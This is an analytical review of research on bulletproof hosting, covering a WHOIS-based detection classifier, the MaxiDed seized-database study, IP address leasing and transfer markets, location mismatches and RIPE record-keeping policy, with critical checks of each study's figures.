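The classifier flagged 44 of ColoCrossing's 7,000 blocks, or 0.6 percent. That may not be suspiciously low, since it flagged less than 0.5 percent of sub-allocations across the whole study (39,000 of more than 8 million). ColoCrossing's share is small compared with the 51 percent at Peg Tech, but nobody knows how many of ColoCrossing's blocks were bad.

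A late flag can still help an investigator trace a reseller's history or find its other blocks. It is much less useful to a company trying to stop attacks, especially if operators move often. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) lists frequently rotating infrastructure and layers of resellers among the typical features of current bulletproof hosts. Intel 471 sells information about cybercrime, and its description doesn't include a measured block lifetime to compare with the 130 days.

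Alrwais and colleagues acknowledge that passive DNS is slow. To judge a block when a provider registers it, they suggest relying more on WHOIS records and on patterns of recycling and rebranding. This would remove the delay but also discard most of the evidence about what customers do.

### Would the figures hold in 2026?

Eleven of the classifier's 14 features come from passive DNS, and content delivery networks can hide much of that evidence. When a website routes its traffic through Cloudflare, the best-known of these networks, a visitor who looks up the site's domain name gets one of Cloudflare's addresses, and Cloudflare fetches the page from the real server. Passive DNS therefore records the domain in Cloudflare's network instead of the reseller's block. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware spread through YouTube, found criminals using Cloudflare in this way, which makes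 the real server hard for researchers and authorities to locate.

Attackers now commonly use Cloudflare's network. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its scanners had marked as malicious. It classified 1.36 million as created by attackers and found 587,784 of these, or 43 percent, on Cloudflare's network. Eight of the ten IP addresses with the most attacker-created domains belonged to Cloudflare, and the top two IPv4 addresses each had more than 230,000.

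Criminals may not be unusual in using content delivery networks. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) looked up the million most popular domains on a February 2026 list and found that content delivery networks with bot detection, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, serve most of the websites. A domain's presence on such a network is therefore weak evidence about its owner.

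Some bad blocks would now fail the 2017 classifier's initial filter. If a /28 had 15 criminal websites and 43 percent of them moved behind Cloudflare, only eight or nine hostnames would remain visible in the block. The filter requires 11, so the classifier would never examine it. Larger blocks might still pass, but they would appear to have fewer customers, fewer active addresses and less turnover. Honest hosts' blocks would change in the same way, so a classifier trained on data from 2016 could produce new false positives as well as new false negatives.

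The loss would be uneven, because mail servers generally have to reveal their own addresses to exchange mail, while phishing sites and shops for stolen data can easily hide theirs. A block full of numbered mail servers, like the /28 in the spam campaign, would probably still stand out. The classifier's malicious examples already came mostly from a register of spam operations, and a version run today might be even more biased towards detecting spammers.

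The 43 percent doesn't translate directly into lost recall. Mashood and Nabeel don't identify the servers behind Cloudflare, and many of them may have nothing to do with bulletproof resellers. Passive DNS may also have recorded a site's real address before its owner started using Cloudflare. Some criminals already used the service in 2016, so the original results include part of the effect. Without a comparable count from that year, nobody can say how much worse the problem has become.

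Other gaps are easier to see. About 12 percent of the malicious domains in the 2026 data had no address in passive DNS. Noroozian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2017 classifier, call it much less effective against sellers whose servers don't appear as separate blocks in WHOIS.

There appears to be no published replication of the 2017 classifier, and only a new test could show how accurate it would be now. In their 2024 paper on BlockFinder, Liu and colleagues criticise its reliance on WHOIS and a limited set of statistics, but they compared BlockFinder with other algorithms and didn't rerun the 2017 method. The closest comparison is a version of their model that used each block's features but ignored its links to other blocks, domains and visitors. It was 77 percent accurate on a test set where calling every block malicious would have scored 75 percent. Its features and data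 differed from those of the 2017 classifier, so this is at most weak evidence that statistics about single blocks aren't enough.

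## What MaxiDed's seized database showed

Researchers who study hosting from outside have to guess which servers a bulletproof operator controls. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police took down one such operator, MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica, and seized records that show which servers it controlled. In the notice *MaxiDed take down*, the Dutch National Police accuse the company of renting servers to criminals who used them for spam and DDoS attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline).

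Dutch police seized about ten servers on 15 May from MaxiDed and a file-sharing service with the same owner, according to a newsletter report that month by Cybercrime Info Netherlands, *Nederlandse Politie haalt groot kinderpornonetwerk uit de lucht*. Police arrested the owner in Thailand and an administrator in Bulgaria. The Thai warrant was for running the file-sharing service, DepFile, according to the Bangkok Post's *Moldovan arrested for running underage porn site*.

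Dutch investigators got MaxiDed's administrative system working again and gave Noroozian and colleagues access to it. Two of these researchers worked for the investigating police unit. The database covered January 2011 to May 2018 and contained the servers on offer, orders, payments and the IP addresses that customers received.

The team checked whether MaxiDed's staff had falsified the database. Its records agreed with a police wiretap that had run for more than two years before the raid, and they included every server package listed in archived copies of MaxiDed's website from 2015 to 2018. A check on payments was less conclusive. The database recorded 31 payments over ten days through WebMoney, an online payment service, but the team could match only 17 of them with WebMoney's own records. About 3 percent of server orders, mostly from the first two years, referred to packages that weren't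 in the database.

The database also contains direct evidence that the operator knew about customers' abuse. In one support conversation, a customer admitted to running a botnet control server and DDoS malware and asked for a fresh operating system, which the administrator installed. When another customer complained that a server was down, the administrator demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to turn it back on.

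### How the marketplace worked

MaxiDed owned very little of what it sold. It had no AS and no address ranges of its own, and 14 outside merchants supplied nearly all the servers on which it allowed abuse. A typical sale went like this:

1. A merchant found a server on offer from a legitimate hosting company, often by copying listings from the company's retail auction site.
2. The merchant listed it on MaxiDed at a higher price and ticked which of 12 kinds of abuse the customer could commit.
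3. A customer paid MaxiDed in advance.
4. The merchant rented the server from the hosting company, which assigned it an address.
5. MaxiDed kept 20 percent of the price and passed on the rest.

The merchant needed no stock and never had to find customers or handle their payments. MaxiDed didn't have to deal with the hosting companies, which might cancel a server at any time. The customers, who didn't know that the merchants existed, bore the risk of cancellation because they had paid in advance and got no refund.

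Over the seven years, merchants listed 56,113 packages, of which 14,931 explicitly allowed some abuse. Customers placed 9,439 orders for the abuse-allowing packages, but four-fifths of those packages never sold. Two merchants offered 89 percent of them and made 70 percent of the sales. (The paper's closing discussion credits these two with 94 percent of sales, a figure that its detailed analysis gives for five merchants.)

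The public list left out the worst uses. Before the raid, one of the researchers asked in MaxiDed's live chat for a server to run malware, spam and a botnet. The operator sent links to suitable packages and said the company didn't mention such uses publicly.

### Servers from 394 providers

Noroozian and colleagues traced the servers sold by the five leading merchants to their upstream providers by looking up each server's address in historical WHOIS data. The servers came from 394 providers. The two dominant merchants used 134 and 276 of them, with little overlap, while the other three used between 4 and 26 each.

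Fifteen providers hosted half of the abuse-allowing servers, and 57 hosted 80 percent. The last two columns of this table are estimates based on those shares, the 9,439 orders, and the 1,620 servers that MaxiDed had active at its peak. They assume that all 1,620 servers were spread across providers in the same proportions.

| Upstream providers | Share of abuse-allowing servers | Rentals per provider over seven years | Active servers per provider at the peak |
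|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 50% | 315 | 54 |
| Next 42 | 30% | 67 | 12 |
| Other 337 | 20% | 6 | 1 |

Even 54 servers would barely change a large hosting company's network score, and a typical provider in the bottom row had only about one at a time.

### The WHOIS test

The 2017 classifier examines address blocks recorded in WHOIS, on the assumption that a bulletproof reseller has such a block. To test that assumption, Noroozian and colleagues started with the 57 providers that hosted 80 percent of the abuse-allowing servers. They selected the 22 they considered reputable, and therefore more likely to keep proper records, then chose ten servers at random from each and read the WHOIS entries by hand.

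Only 24 percent of the 220 servers were in a block that the provider had recorded as sub-allocated to somebody else. MaxiDed's name was not in any of those records. The names in them may not have been the merchants' either, because a merchant could have rented from an honest reseller. The other 76 percent had no visible sub-allocation, so any abuse from them would have counted against the provider.

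The 24 percent figure is less precise than a sample of 220 would normally give, because servers from the same provider tend to have the same kind of record. If each provider recorded either all of its customers or none, the sample would amount to 22 independent cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 45 percent. Sub-allocations were probably even rarer at the 35 providers that the team left out. The paper doesn't name the 22 providers, so it's unclear how well they represent the supply in Moldova, which had more of the abuse-allowing servers than any other country.

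The date of the lookups could shift the figure the other way. Noroozian and colleagues don't say whether they used WHOIS records from the time of each rental or current ones. Alrwais and colleagues had found that 78 percent of their known bad blocks later disappeared from WHOIS. If Noroozian and colleagues used current records, some of the servers without a sub-allocation may once have had one.

Even at 45 percent, most of the servers would have been outside any recorded customer block. A detector that needs such a block could find at most 24 percent of servers like those in the sample, however good its other features were. The 2017 classifier flagged a third of the blocks behind its authors' own purchases. If it flagged the same share of MaxiDed's recorded blocks, it would find about 8 percent of the servers, before any losses from its initial filter.

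The classifier actually covers a little more, because it also examines smaller blocks that a provider has recorded for its own use. A MaxiDed server could easily have been in one of those blocks, but the classifier would then assess it together with all the provider's other customers in the block.

### Why a single server gives a detector nothing to group

Suppose a hosting company keeps a pool of 1,024 addresses for retail customers and records it in WHOIS as one block. The pool has 600 servers, with 5,000 hostnames between them. A merchant rents one of these servers for a MaxiDed customer, who puts three phishing sites on it.

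The 2017 classifier would average the three phishing sites with the 5,000 other hostnames, so turnover, hostname age and the share of addresses in use would barely change. Even if the merchant rented ten servers, they would make up less than 1 percent of the pool's addresses. If the classifier did flag the block, it would also flag about 590 other customers.

Searching for smaller clusters wouldn't help much. The company assigns whichever address is free, so the merchant's ten servers are probably scattered across the pool. Mahjoub's method of matching software on neighbouring addresses worked because the attackers had reserved whole ranges. MaxiDed's customers chose their own operating systems, so even two of its servers on neighbouring addresses might have no software in common.

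The hosting provider has better information than WHOIS because it knows which account pays for each server. Some merchants signed up as resellers and used the provider's software interface to import its offers automatically. Those providers could have reviewed all of a merchant's servers together, unless the merchant had split them among several accounts. But as far as the team could tell, most merchants had no reseller agreement and looked like ordinary retail customers.

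MANTIS could still flag the three phishing sites, but that wouldn't connect them to the merchant's other servers or to MaxiDed.

### How much of the abuse reached blocklists

Noroozian and colleagues used passive DNS to find the domain names on MaxiDed's addresses from 2016 to 2018, then compared both with six feeds of phishing, malware, spam and botnet reports. Clean-MX flagged the most addresses in 2016, 85 out of 985. In 2017, Spamhaus's domain blocklist matched the most, 40 out of 906. Together, the feeds covered at most 13 percent of addresses in 2016 and 8 percent in 2017, upper bounds that assume no address appeared in more than one feed.

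The paper doesn't break these matches down by provider. If the 85 addresses were distributed like the servers, each of the top 15 providers would have had about three, and only one in 20 of the smallest providers would have had any, so an analyst looking for blocks with four listed addresses would have found very few.

The team calls the coverage disappointing and says it confirms that blocklisting generally fails to disrupt abuse. That judgment is a little harsh, because a third of MaxiDed's customers never bought an abuse-allowing server, and many of the others wanted one for pirated films, pornography or private connections, which these feeds don't cover. The feeds did better with domains. In 2017, Spamhaus listed 19 percent of the registered domains on MaxiDed's servers (696 of 3,573), compared with 4 percent of the addresses.

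MaxiDed had 1,620 active servers at its peak, but the team counted fewer than 1,000 addresses in each of the three years. Many servers probably had no domain name pointing to them. Servers used for scanning or DDoS attacks don't need one, so the 2017 classifier would have had no passive DNS records for them.

### Short rentals

The database recorded when each server went into service and when it stopped. Noroozian and colleagues sorted the servers by the riskiest abuse that the merchant allowed, whether or not the customer went that far:

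| Riskiest abuse allowed | Servers | Median lease | Ended early | Extended | Median days lost if ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,831 | 91 days | 16% | 46% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 1,437 | 92 days | 18% | 34% | 23 |
| Double VPNs, servers for sharing torrents | 2,834 | 90 days | 23% | 25% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, pharmacies, ignoring copyright complaints | 3,792 | 61 days | 20% | 35% | 13 |
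| Scanning the internet | 558 | 46 days | 15% | 36% | 3 |
| Faking source addresses, mostly for DDoS attacks | 804 | 31 days | 19% | 26% | 6 |

Customers with riskier plans chose shorter leases, so they had less to lose when a provider cut them off. Leases on servers that allowed faked source addresses were no more likely to end early than the rest, but they were a third as long as those for file sharing. Overall, about four in five servers that allowed abuse lasted to the end of the lease or beyond.

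The 2017 classifier's average delay of 130 days is more than four times the median lease on the riskiest servers. Some customers extended their leases, but most would have left by the time the classifier raised a flag, and the provider might already have given the address to a legitimate customer.

MaxiDed gave its customers little protection. It would reinstall a system or move files to a new server for a fee, but customers mostly protected themselves by treating servers as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the term "bulletproof hosting" with "agile abuse enablers".

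### How far MaxiDed represents the trade

For comparison, the team counted the servers and hosting plans advertised by five bulletproof sellers that were in the 2017 study and still appeared to be operating. The five advertised 94 in total, ranging from 3 to 55 each. MaxiDed was offering 2,921 packages that allowed abuse when police took it down, about 31 times as many as the five combined.

This shows that MaxiDed had a much larger catalogue, but not that it had more customers. Its merchants copied listings in bulk, and most of those listings never sold, while a seller with three packages may have sold each of them many times. Nobody has the smaller sellers' sales records. Noroozian and colleagues consider MaxiDed a major player but acknowledge that they didn't systematically study its market position.

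The smaller sellers may also get their servers differently. Alrwais and colleagues bought addresses in 21 sub-allocations, which looks more favourable to a block-based detector than MaxiDed's 24 percent. But their count could include blocks the provider managed itself, whereas Noroozian and colleagues looked for evidence that the provider had passed the block to someone else.

More recent evidence suggests a trade with many sellers. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) analysed 1.1 million messages posted in 167 criminal Telegram communities between January 2023 and March 2025. Their text classifier identified about 207,000 of these as adverts for servers, proxies, mail systems and similar services. The adverts came from 2,010 accounts or channels, and the ten busiest posted 18 percent of them. Half of the adverts appeared in one community.

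The number of adverts doesn't show how much was sold, and one seller can have several accounts. When Ricaldi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, roughly one in five of the supposed adverts was not an advert. Still, it would be surprising if a single marketplace supplied most of this trade. The adverts also don't show whether the sellers rent single servers, as MaxiDed's merchants did, or whole blocks.

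Cimpanu (2025) reported in *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* that in April 2025 someone leaked files from Media Land, one of the largest bulletproof hosts, with details of its customers and what they hosted. If the files include server addresses, researchers could eventually repeat the WHOIS test on this second set of internal records.

For now, the 76 percent figure is a good measure only of what one large marketplace could hide, not of the whole trade. The case does show that an operator can sell thousands of servers without ever having an IP address block recorded in its name.

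### Two merchants and fifteen providers

Noroozian and colleagues identified two points in MaxiDed's supply chain where outside pressure might have hurt it: the two merchants who made 70 percent of the abuse-allowing sales, and the 15 providers that hosted half of the servers.

Removing the two merchants would have seriously damaged MaxiDed, at least for a while, but only someone with inside access could have known about them, because neither WHOIS nor MaxiDed's website named them. They probably lost no more than some unpaid invoices in the police raid, and could have moved to another marketplace.

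The team thinks the 15 providers would also have been hard to identify from outside, but this seems too pessimistic, because anyone who rented a server from MaxiDed received an address that reveals the provider. If each purchase had a 50 percent chance of coming from one of the top 15, and those 15 were equally likely, 40 purchases would have identified about 11 of them. Using the cheaper virtual servers, at a median of $35 a month, this would have cost about $1,400.

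Knowing which providers were involved might not have achieved much, though. Only five of the 15 supplied both dominant merchants, so neither merchant seems to have depended on any particular provider. If all 15 had refused to serve them, the merchants could have turned to hundreds of other providers that already supplied MaxiDed.

### Whether higher costs would work better than detection

MaxiDed's accounts suggest another approach, making the business too expensive to run. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, the prices were $35 and $25. These premiums of 54 and 40 percent had to cover MaxiDed's cut and compensate the merchant for the extra trouble.

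MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and paid $3.1 million to merchants and providers. That left about $281,000 to cover staff and rent. A 9 percent rise in its payments to suppliers would have wiped that out. By 2017 the company was losing money, and Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small increase in costs might make such a business unsustainable.

MaxiDed's owners had another reason to keep it going, which weakens the argument. They also owned DepFile, which ran on servers rented through MaxiDed and never paid its bills of about $399,000. DepFile made a profit of $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018. In 2017 it made almost $1.2 million while MaxiDed lost $306,000, so the owners could have absorbed much higher costs.

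Customers on the most harmful plans could probably also have afforded higher prices. Packages that allowed faked source addresses had a median price of $174 a month, three and a half times the median for packages that allowed no abuse. Higher costs might have driven away people sharing films long before affecting anyone running DDoS attacks.

Payment companies caused MaxiDed trouble. PayPal became much harder for it to use during 2015, and it dropped PayPal in early 2018. But by the time of the raid, MaxiDed had taken in $1.3 million through bitcoin, nearly as much as through WebMoney, and it had added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017.

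Governments have since sanctioned operators directly. Intel 471 lists American sanctions against the bulletproof host Aeza Group in July 2025, and joint American, British and Australian sanctions against Media Land that November. Sanctions can raise costs for a company with a known name and regular suppliers, but they are much harder to apply to an anonymous merchant who rents one server at a time.

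Hosting companies could raise abusive customers' costs by ending their rentals sooner. On the riskiest servers, customers had a 19 percent chance of losing the server early, typically with six days left on a 31-day lease. At $174 a month, the average loss was roughly $6 per rental, or 4 percent of the price. If providers had ended half of these leases at the midpoint, the average loss would have been about $44, or a quarter of the price. To do this, a provider would have to notice abuse on a single server within two weeks.

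Stricter identity checks at sign-up don't require providers to notice abuse, so they would add to a merchant's costs for every new account, including those that never draw a complaint. However, most providers would have to introduce them at about the same time, because a merchant who already rents from 276 companies can easily avoid a few that ask for a passport.

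## Leased addresses and layered companies

MaxiDed's merchants rented one server at a time, usually without a customer block in WHOIS. An operator who wants more control can rent the parts of a hosting company from different suppliers: a registered company, data-centre space, an internet connection and a few hundred IP addresses. This leaves more traces than renting a single server. A block of 256 or more addresses can have its own route, and anyone can compare the network that announces it with the company that holds it.

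### A host assembled from parts

Arnold compares two bulletproof hosts that both kept their servers in the Netherlands. One owns nearly everything it uses, while the other, now closed, rented most of it:

| Part | Host that owns its parts | Host that rented its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Several long-running British, Dutch and Seychelles companies | A disposable American shell company with anonymous directors |
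| Data centre | Its own | Rented space, with occasional visits by key staff |
| Servers | Its own | Partly its own |
| Connectivity | Several major carriers, plus Dutch exchange points through decoy internet providers | Reseller services from the data centre operator, including a decoy carrier |
| Addresses | Allocated directly by RIPE NCC, rarely changed | Leased from several brokers, partly through the data centre operator |
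| Sales | Public websites that are easy to trace to the companies | A non-public website, probably advertised on forums and through seemingly unrelated brands |

The shell company can sign the contracts, which keeps the names of the people behind it off them. It rents a rack, buys connectivity and leases addresses from a broker, a company that arranges sales and rentals of IP addresses and sometimes rents out its own. The addresses work only once a network announces them. That network can be the operator's own AS, the data centre's or a cloud company's, since several large clouds let customers bring their own addresses.

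Arnold calls this arrangement "separation of liabilities" because each supplier is responsible for only one part of the business. The decoy companies can also contest suspensions. One host, since closed, bought connectivity through American shell companies that posed as internet providers. When a data centre was about to suspend the service, it received legal threats arguing that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' abuse.

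Leased addresses are easy to replace. If a broker takes back a block, the operator leases another from a different broker and renumbers the servers. Spamhaus has seen several operations do this, and Arnold concludes that freezing or withdrawing addresses won't stop them. He doesn't say how many operations switched or how long they were offline. Some hosts prefer to keep their addresses. In August 2025, Spamhaus saw an American bulletproof host buy blocks it had previously leased.

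In the Dutch comparison, the host that rented its parts closed, so the comparison doesn't show that renting makes a host last longer. The other host survived a police raid in 2020, but only after removing most of the malware, phishing and botnet servers from its network. It now seems to limit its customers' abuse to pirated films and similar content.

### Why so many addresses are for rent

Honest companies also lease addresses, partly because addresses are scarce. Under RIPE's current policy, a provider must join a waiting list to get addresses from the registry and can receive at most one /24. Anyone who needs more has to buy or lease them. Du and colleagues give two other ordinary reasons for leasing. Some cloud companies charge extra for their own addresses but not for addresses the customer brings, and commercial VPN services rent new blocks for short periods to get around streaming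 sites' regional restrictions.

Most registries have stayed neutral on leasing. ARIN clarified in 2023 that companies may lease out addresses they already hold, but can't use leasing as a reason to request more.

### Inferring a lease from routing

Du and colleagues' method looks for blocks whose holder doesn't provide the connectivity. It therefore leaves out the typical small reseller, which gets both addresses and connectivity from one hosting company. The method works as follows:

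1. Take all WHOIS blocks of at least a /24 and arrange them in a tree, with the registry's original allocations at the top and the smallest recorded blocks at the bottom.
2. Find the AS numbers that belong to the holder of each top block.
3. Look up which networks announce the top and bottom blocks, using routing data from 1 to 15 April 2024.
4. If a bottom block has its own announcement, check whether the announcing network has a known business link with the holder's network. If it has none, count the block as leased.

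The paper's example is 213.210.33.0/24, which lies inside GCI Network's 213.210.0.0/18. GCI announces the /18 from its own AS8851, but Google's AS15169 announces the /24. The method finds no relationship between the two networks, so it classifies the /24 as leased. The WHOIS record supports this, because the account that manages the record belongs to IPXO, a large address broker. A neighbouring block, 213.210.2.0/23, has no announcement of its own, so GCI probably carries its traffic and the block probably belongs to an ordinary customer.

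In RIPE's region, the method sorted the bottom blocks like this:

| Routing of the block | Inference | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the block nor its parent is announced | Unused | 63,670 |
| Only the parent is announced | Holder's customer | 204,337 |
| Announced by a network related to the holder | Holder's customer | 59,094 |
| Announced by an unrelated network | Leased | 28,646 |

Across all five registries, it found 47,318 leased blocks, or 4.1 percent of the blocks announced on the internet. Leased blocks tend to be small, so they made up only 0.9 percent of announced address space.

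### Where the method goes wrong

The method had 98 percent precision and 82 percent recall in its test. Of the 1,743 leases it missed, 1,605 weren't announced at the time, and the other 138 were in address space that predates the registries. The method isn't designed to detect either kind, so it detected all 7,735 leases within its scope.

But the leases in the test came from WHOIS blocks that carried a known broker's account name, so the result doesn't cover unrecorded leases. If a holder rents out a /24 without creating a record for it, the tree has no bottom block to check. The method also requires an exact match between the recorded block and the announced one, so it can miss a leased /24 recorded only as part of a /22. Arnold reports that some brokers keep such poor records that their involvement isn't visible in current public data. Recall for bulletproof operators who use those brokers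 could be far below 82 percent.

The precision figure has a similar weakness, because all the non-leased blocks in the test came from five large internet providers, including AT&T and Comcast. Of the 121 false positives, 110 belonged to Vodafone, whose subsidiaries use separate networks that the method didn't recognise as related. The same problem appeared in the full scan. PSINet, an internet provider that stopped operating in 2002 and was then taken over by Cogent, accounted for 1,233 of the 12,330 supposed leases in ARIN's region. Du and colleagues say most of these were errors.

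A company that gets connectivity from both the address holder and a second provider can also look like a lessee. Small hosting businesses might well do this for reliability, but the test set contained none.

### Abuse in leased and other space

Du and colleagues then checked whether networks with bad reputations announced the leased blocks more often than other blocks:

| Blocks announced by | Leased blocks | Other blocks |
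|---|---|---|
| A network on Spamhaus's list of abusive networks | 1.1% (541 of 47,318) | 0.2% (2,224 of 1,100,025) |
| A suspected serial hijacker | 13.3% (6,312) | 3.1% (33,503) |

By the first measure, leased blocks are more than five times as likely as other blocks to be on listed networks, but almost 99 percent of them are not. If an analyst treated every lease as a sign of abuse, precision would be 1.1 percent and recall about 20 percent, because four-fifths of the blocks on listed networks weren't leased.

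A lease should still raise suspicion slightly. If one announced block in 1,000 belongs to a bulletproof operator, and such operators are as overrepresented among leases as listed networks are, then a leased block has about a one in 200 chance of belonging to one.

Both rows of the table measure the announcing network, which may not be the lessee. If a criminal leased a block and brought it to Google's cloud, the block would count as clean because Google's network isn't on the list. An honest lessee's block would count as abusive if the provider announcing it were on the list.

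The second row is also less convincing because the suspected hijackers come from Testart and colleagues' classifier, which treats short-lived announcements and blocks from several registries as warning signs. A hosting company with many customers on short leases would show both. Du and colleagues acknowledge that leasing can be mistaken for a routing attack, so some of the 13.3 percent may be companies that carry a lot of leased space. The classifier also used routing data from 2014 to 2018, while the leases are from 2024.

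Leasing addresses instead of hijacking them can help an abusive operator pass routing security checks. The holder of a block can publish a route origin authorisation (ROA), a signed record of which AS may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. A hijacker's announcement fails this check, but a lessee's passes if the holder or broker has authorised it. Du and colleagues found networks on the Spamhaus list in 1.6 percent of the ROAs for leased blocks, compared with 0.2 percent for other blocks.

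Brokers can use the same records to prevent abuse. Between customers, IPXO sometimes authorises AS0, a number that no network can use, so that other networks can reject any announcement of the block. An archive of ROAs can therefore show when one lease ended and the next began, even if WHOIS doesn't.

### Addresses that change owners

Operators can also buy addresses outright. *A First Look at the Misuse and Abuse of the IPv4 Transfer Market* (Giotsas, Livadariu and Gigis, 2020) examines 30,335 transfers that the registries reported between October 2009 and August 2019. About 59 percent were labelled as sales and 32 percent as mergers or acquisitions. It compares the transferred blocks with more than ten years of blocklists, including an archive of 51 million reports about 662,000 addresses.

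| Share with at least one blocklisted address | Transferred | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Announced blocks, any abuse | 40% | 6% |
| Individual /24s, any abuse | 6% | 1% |
| Announced blocks, malware | 25.3% | 6.2% |
| Announced blocks, phishing | 11.6% | 2% |
| Announced blocks, fraudulent services | 9.6% | 0.22% |
| Announced blocks, spam | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The 40 percent figure exaggerates the problem because a large block is more likely to contain at least one blocklisted address. A single Comcast block transferred in an acquisition holds 32,768 /24s and had only 289 blocklist reports, but the whole block counts as blocklisted. Comparing individual /24s is fairer. Transferred /24s were about six times as likely as others to have a listed address, but 94 percent had none.

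The paper also says that transferred space contained 61 percent of all blocklisted addresses, which doesn't fit its breakdown by type. Transferred space had no more than 55 percent of the addresses listed for any type, and only 36 percent of those listed for malware, by far the most common type in the main archive.

The timing suggests that much of the abuse began under the new owners. Blocklisting peaked within a year after the transfer. Some address blocks had been unused before the transfer, which could explain the rise, so the team looked separately at blocks that had active machines at least a month before it. Abuse on these also peaked after the transfer, but not until more than a year had passed.

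The buyers weren't necessarily criminals, since a hosting company that buys addresses and rents them to thousands of customers will have some abuse. The team tried to allow for this by excluding large cloud companies and internet providers, but smaller hosting companies remained in the data. The share of blocklisted address blocks barely changed after the exclusion.

Networks with bad reputations were more likely to trade addresses than others. The team compiled a list of suspected hijackers, bulletproof hosts and networks that kept botnet control servers online for over two weeks. Of these, 47 percent had bought or sold addresses, compared with 15 percent of all networks in the routing table. Almost a third of those that traded had done both. Among networks that both bought and sold, the density of blocklisted addresses fell at the transfer date and rose again soon afterwards. One would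 expect this if they were trading tainted blocks for clean ones, since some blocklists remove entries when a block changes hands.

### Registered on one continent, used on another

An operator with an American company, European IP addresses and Asian servers might stand out if someone compared all three locations. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) did this on a large scale, comparing the regions of each address block's registry, its registered organisation's postal address and its machines.

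They located the machines by measuring how quickly they replied to messages from 20 points around the world. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Each registry's region had three of the measuring points, and five were in the registered organisation's country. The method made no mistakes on 91 test servers with known locations.

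The team sampled a fifth of the IPv4 blocks that had a suitable machine to test, and got results for 62,084. The regions of the registry, organisation and machines all matched for 98.2 percent of these blocks. In another 1.1 percent, the machines were in the organisation's region but outside the registry's. The remaining 459 blocks, or 0.7 percent, had a more suspicious mismatch. Only 92.2 percent of African addresses were fully consistent, compared with more than 99.6 percent in RIPE's region.

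These are minimum figures. A commercial company repeated the measurements with more than 800 of its own servers. Among the roughly 82,000 IPv4 blocks that both systems tested, the company found 777 with machines outside the registry's region. The public system had detected only about a quarter of those.

Beverly and colleagues used Du and colleagues' data to check whether leasing explained the mismatches. (They cite the 4.1 percent as a share of IPv4 address space, but it is a share of announced blocks.) Where the registry and organisation matched but the machines were elsewhere, 42.9 percent of the African blocks and 19 percent of the RIPE blocks were leased. The share was below 13 percent in the other three regions. Leasing is therefore one cause of mismatched locations, but not the main one.

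A mismatch is also poor evidence of abuse. ARIN told the team about a hosting company that used ARIN addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia, and said such mismatches don't violate its policy. The African registry has stricter rules. Its staff reviewed 106 inconsistent blocks and judged that 77 violated the rules, 19 were acceptable and ten were unclear. But those rules cover where a company uses its addresses, so a violation doesn't show that the company hosts criminals.

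A bulletproof host can easily pass this test. Suppose the Dutch host with the American shell company leased RIPE addresses from a European broker. The WHOIS record would show a mismatch if it named the shell company, but if it listed only the broker, everything would appear to be in Europe.

### Missing and outdated records

Giotsas and colleagues found that 65 percent of transferred blocks had no change in the announcing network that matched the reported transfer date. In 15 percent of cases, the buyer had already been announcing the block a year earlier. Not all of these mismatches are errors. After a merger, the same network may keep announcing the same addresses, and a lessee who buys the block it was renting has no reason to change its routing. But an investigator who relies on the transfer date could easily blame the wrong company for abuse.

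ROAs can become outdated too. Of the 15,663 ROAs that covered transferred blocks, 951 named a different network from the one announcing the addresses. For about 40 percent of the affected blocks, the mismatch lasted more than a year.

Finding someone to ask for a correction is often hard. Beverly and colleagues found a contact email address for only 41 percent of RIPE's IPv4 records, compared with 99 percent of ARIN's. They wrote to 16 network contacts about their findings and got no replies. The broker IPXO was more helpful and asked its customers about ten African blocks that seemed to be in Europe or Asia. It corrected two records. Customers disputed the findings for another two, and IPXO couldn't get confirmation for the other six, so even a cooperative broker may not know where its customers use the addresses.

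### One record for many customers

RIPE is less able than it once was to enforce its requirement to register every assignment and keep the records correct, because it has hardly any new IPv4 addresses to withhold. Between May 2021 and August 2023, the number of allocations without recorded customer assignments grew 18.4 percent to 19,221.

The status AGGREGATED-BY-LIR, which lets a provider record many customers together, was meant to help with this. Tore Anderson, one of its two proposers, explained it with an invented example in the discussion that followed Dall'Ara's *2023-04 New Policy Proposal (Add AGGREGATED-BY-LIR status for IPv4 PA assignments)* (2023). A small company rents out virtual servers from 192.0.2.0/24. Alice has a web server at 192.0.2.1 and a mail server at 192.0.2.4, while Bob has a game server at 192.0.2.2 and his hair salon's website at 192.0.2.3. Under the old rules,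 the company needed four records, usually with its own contact details in each, because privacy law kept Alice's and Bob's names out. Under the new rules, it can create a single record for all 256 addresses and need not update it when customers change.

Replacing four records that have the same contact details with one removes dates and boundaries but keeps the names. Under Alrwais and colleagues' measure, a provider with one permanent record would have a recycling rate of zero even if all its customers changed every week.

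Europol objected in December 2023 that the loss of detail would slow down investigations. Anderson and his co-proposer conceded that if police trace abuse to 192.0.2.9, a single record for the /24 doesn't show whether 192.0.2.10 has the same customer. An optional field for the size of each assignment would solve this. The two addresses would belong to the same customer if each customer had a /30, but to different customers if each had a /31. The proposers offered to make the field mandatory, but according to RIPE's *Last Call* they later suggested that a fixed size be optional, and the published policy doesn't require one.

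All entries in a combined record must have the same contact details, so a reseller with its own technical contact should keep a separate entry. A reseller that divides a block among its own customers should also have a sub-allocation, which is a different kind of record. But the provider may not know that its customer is reselling.

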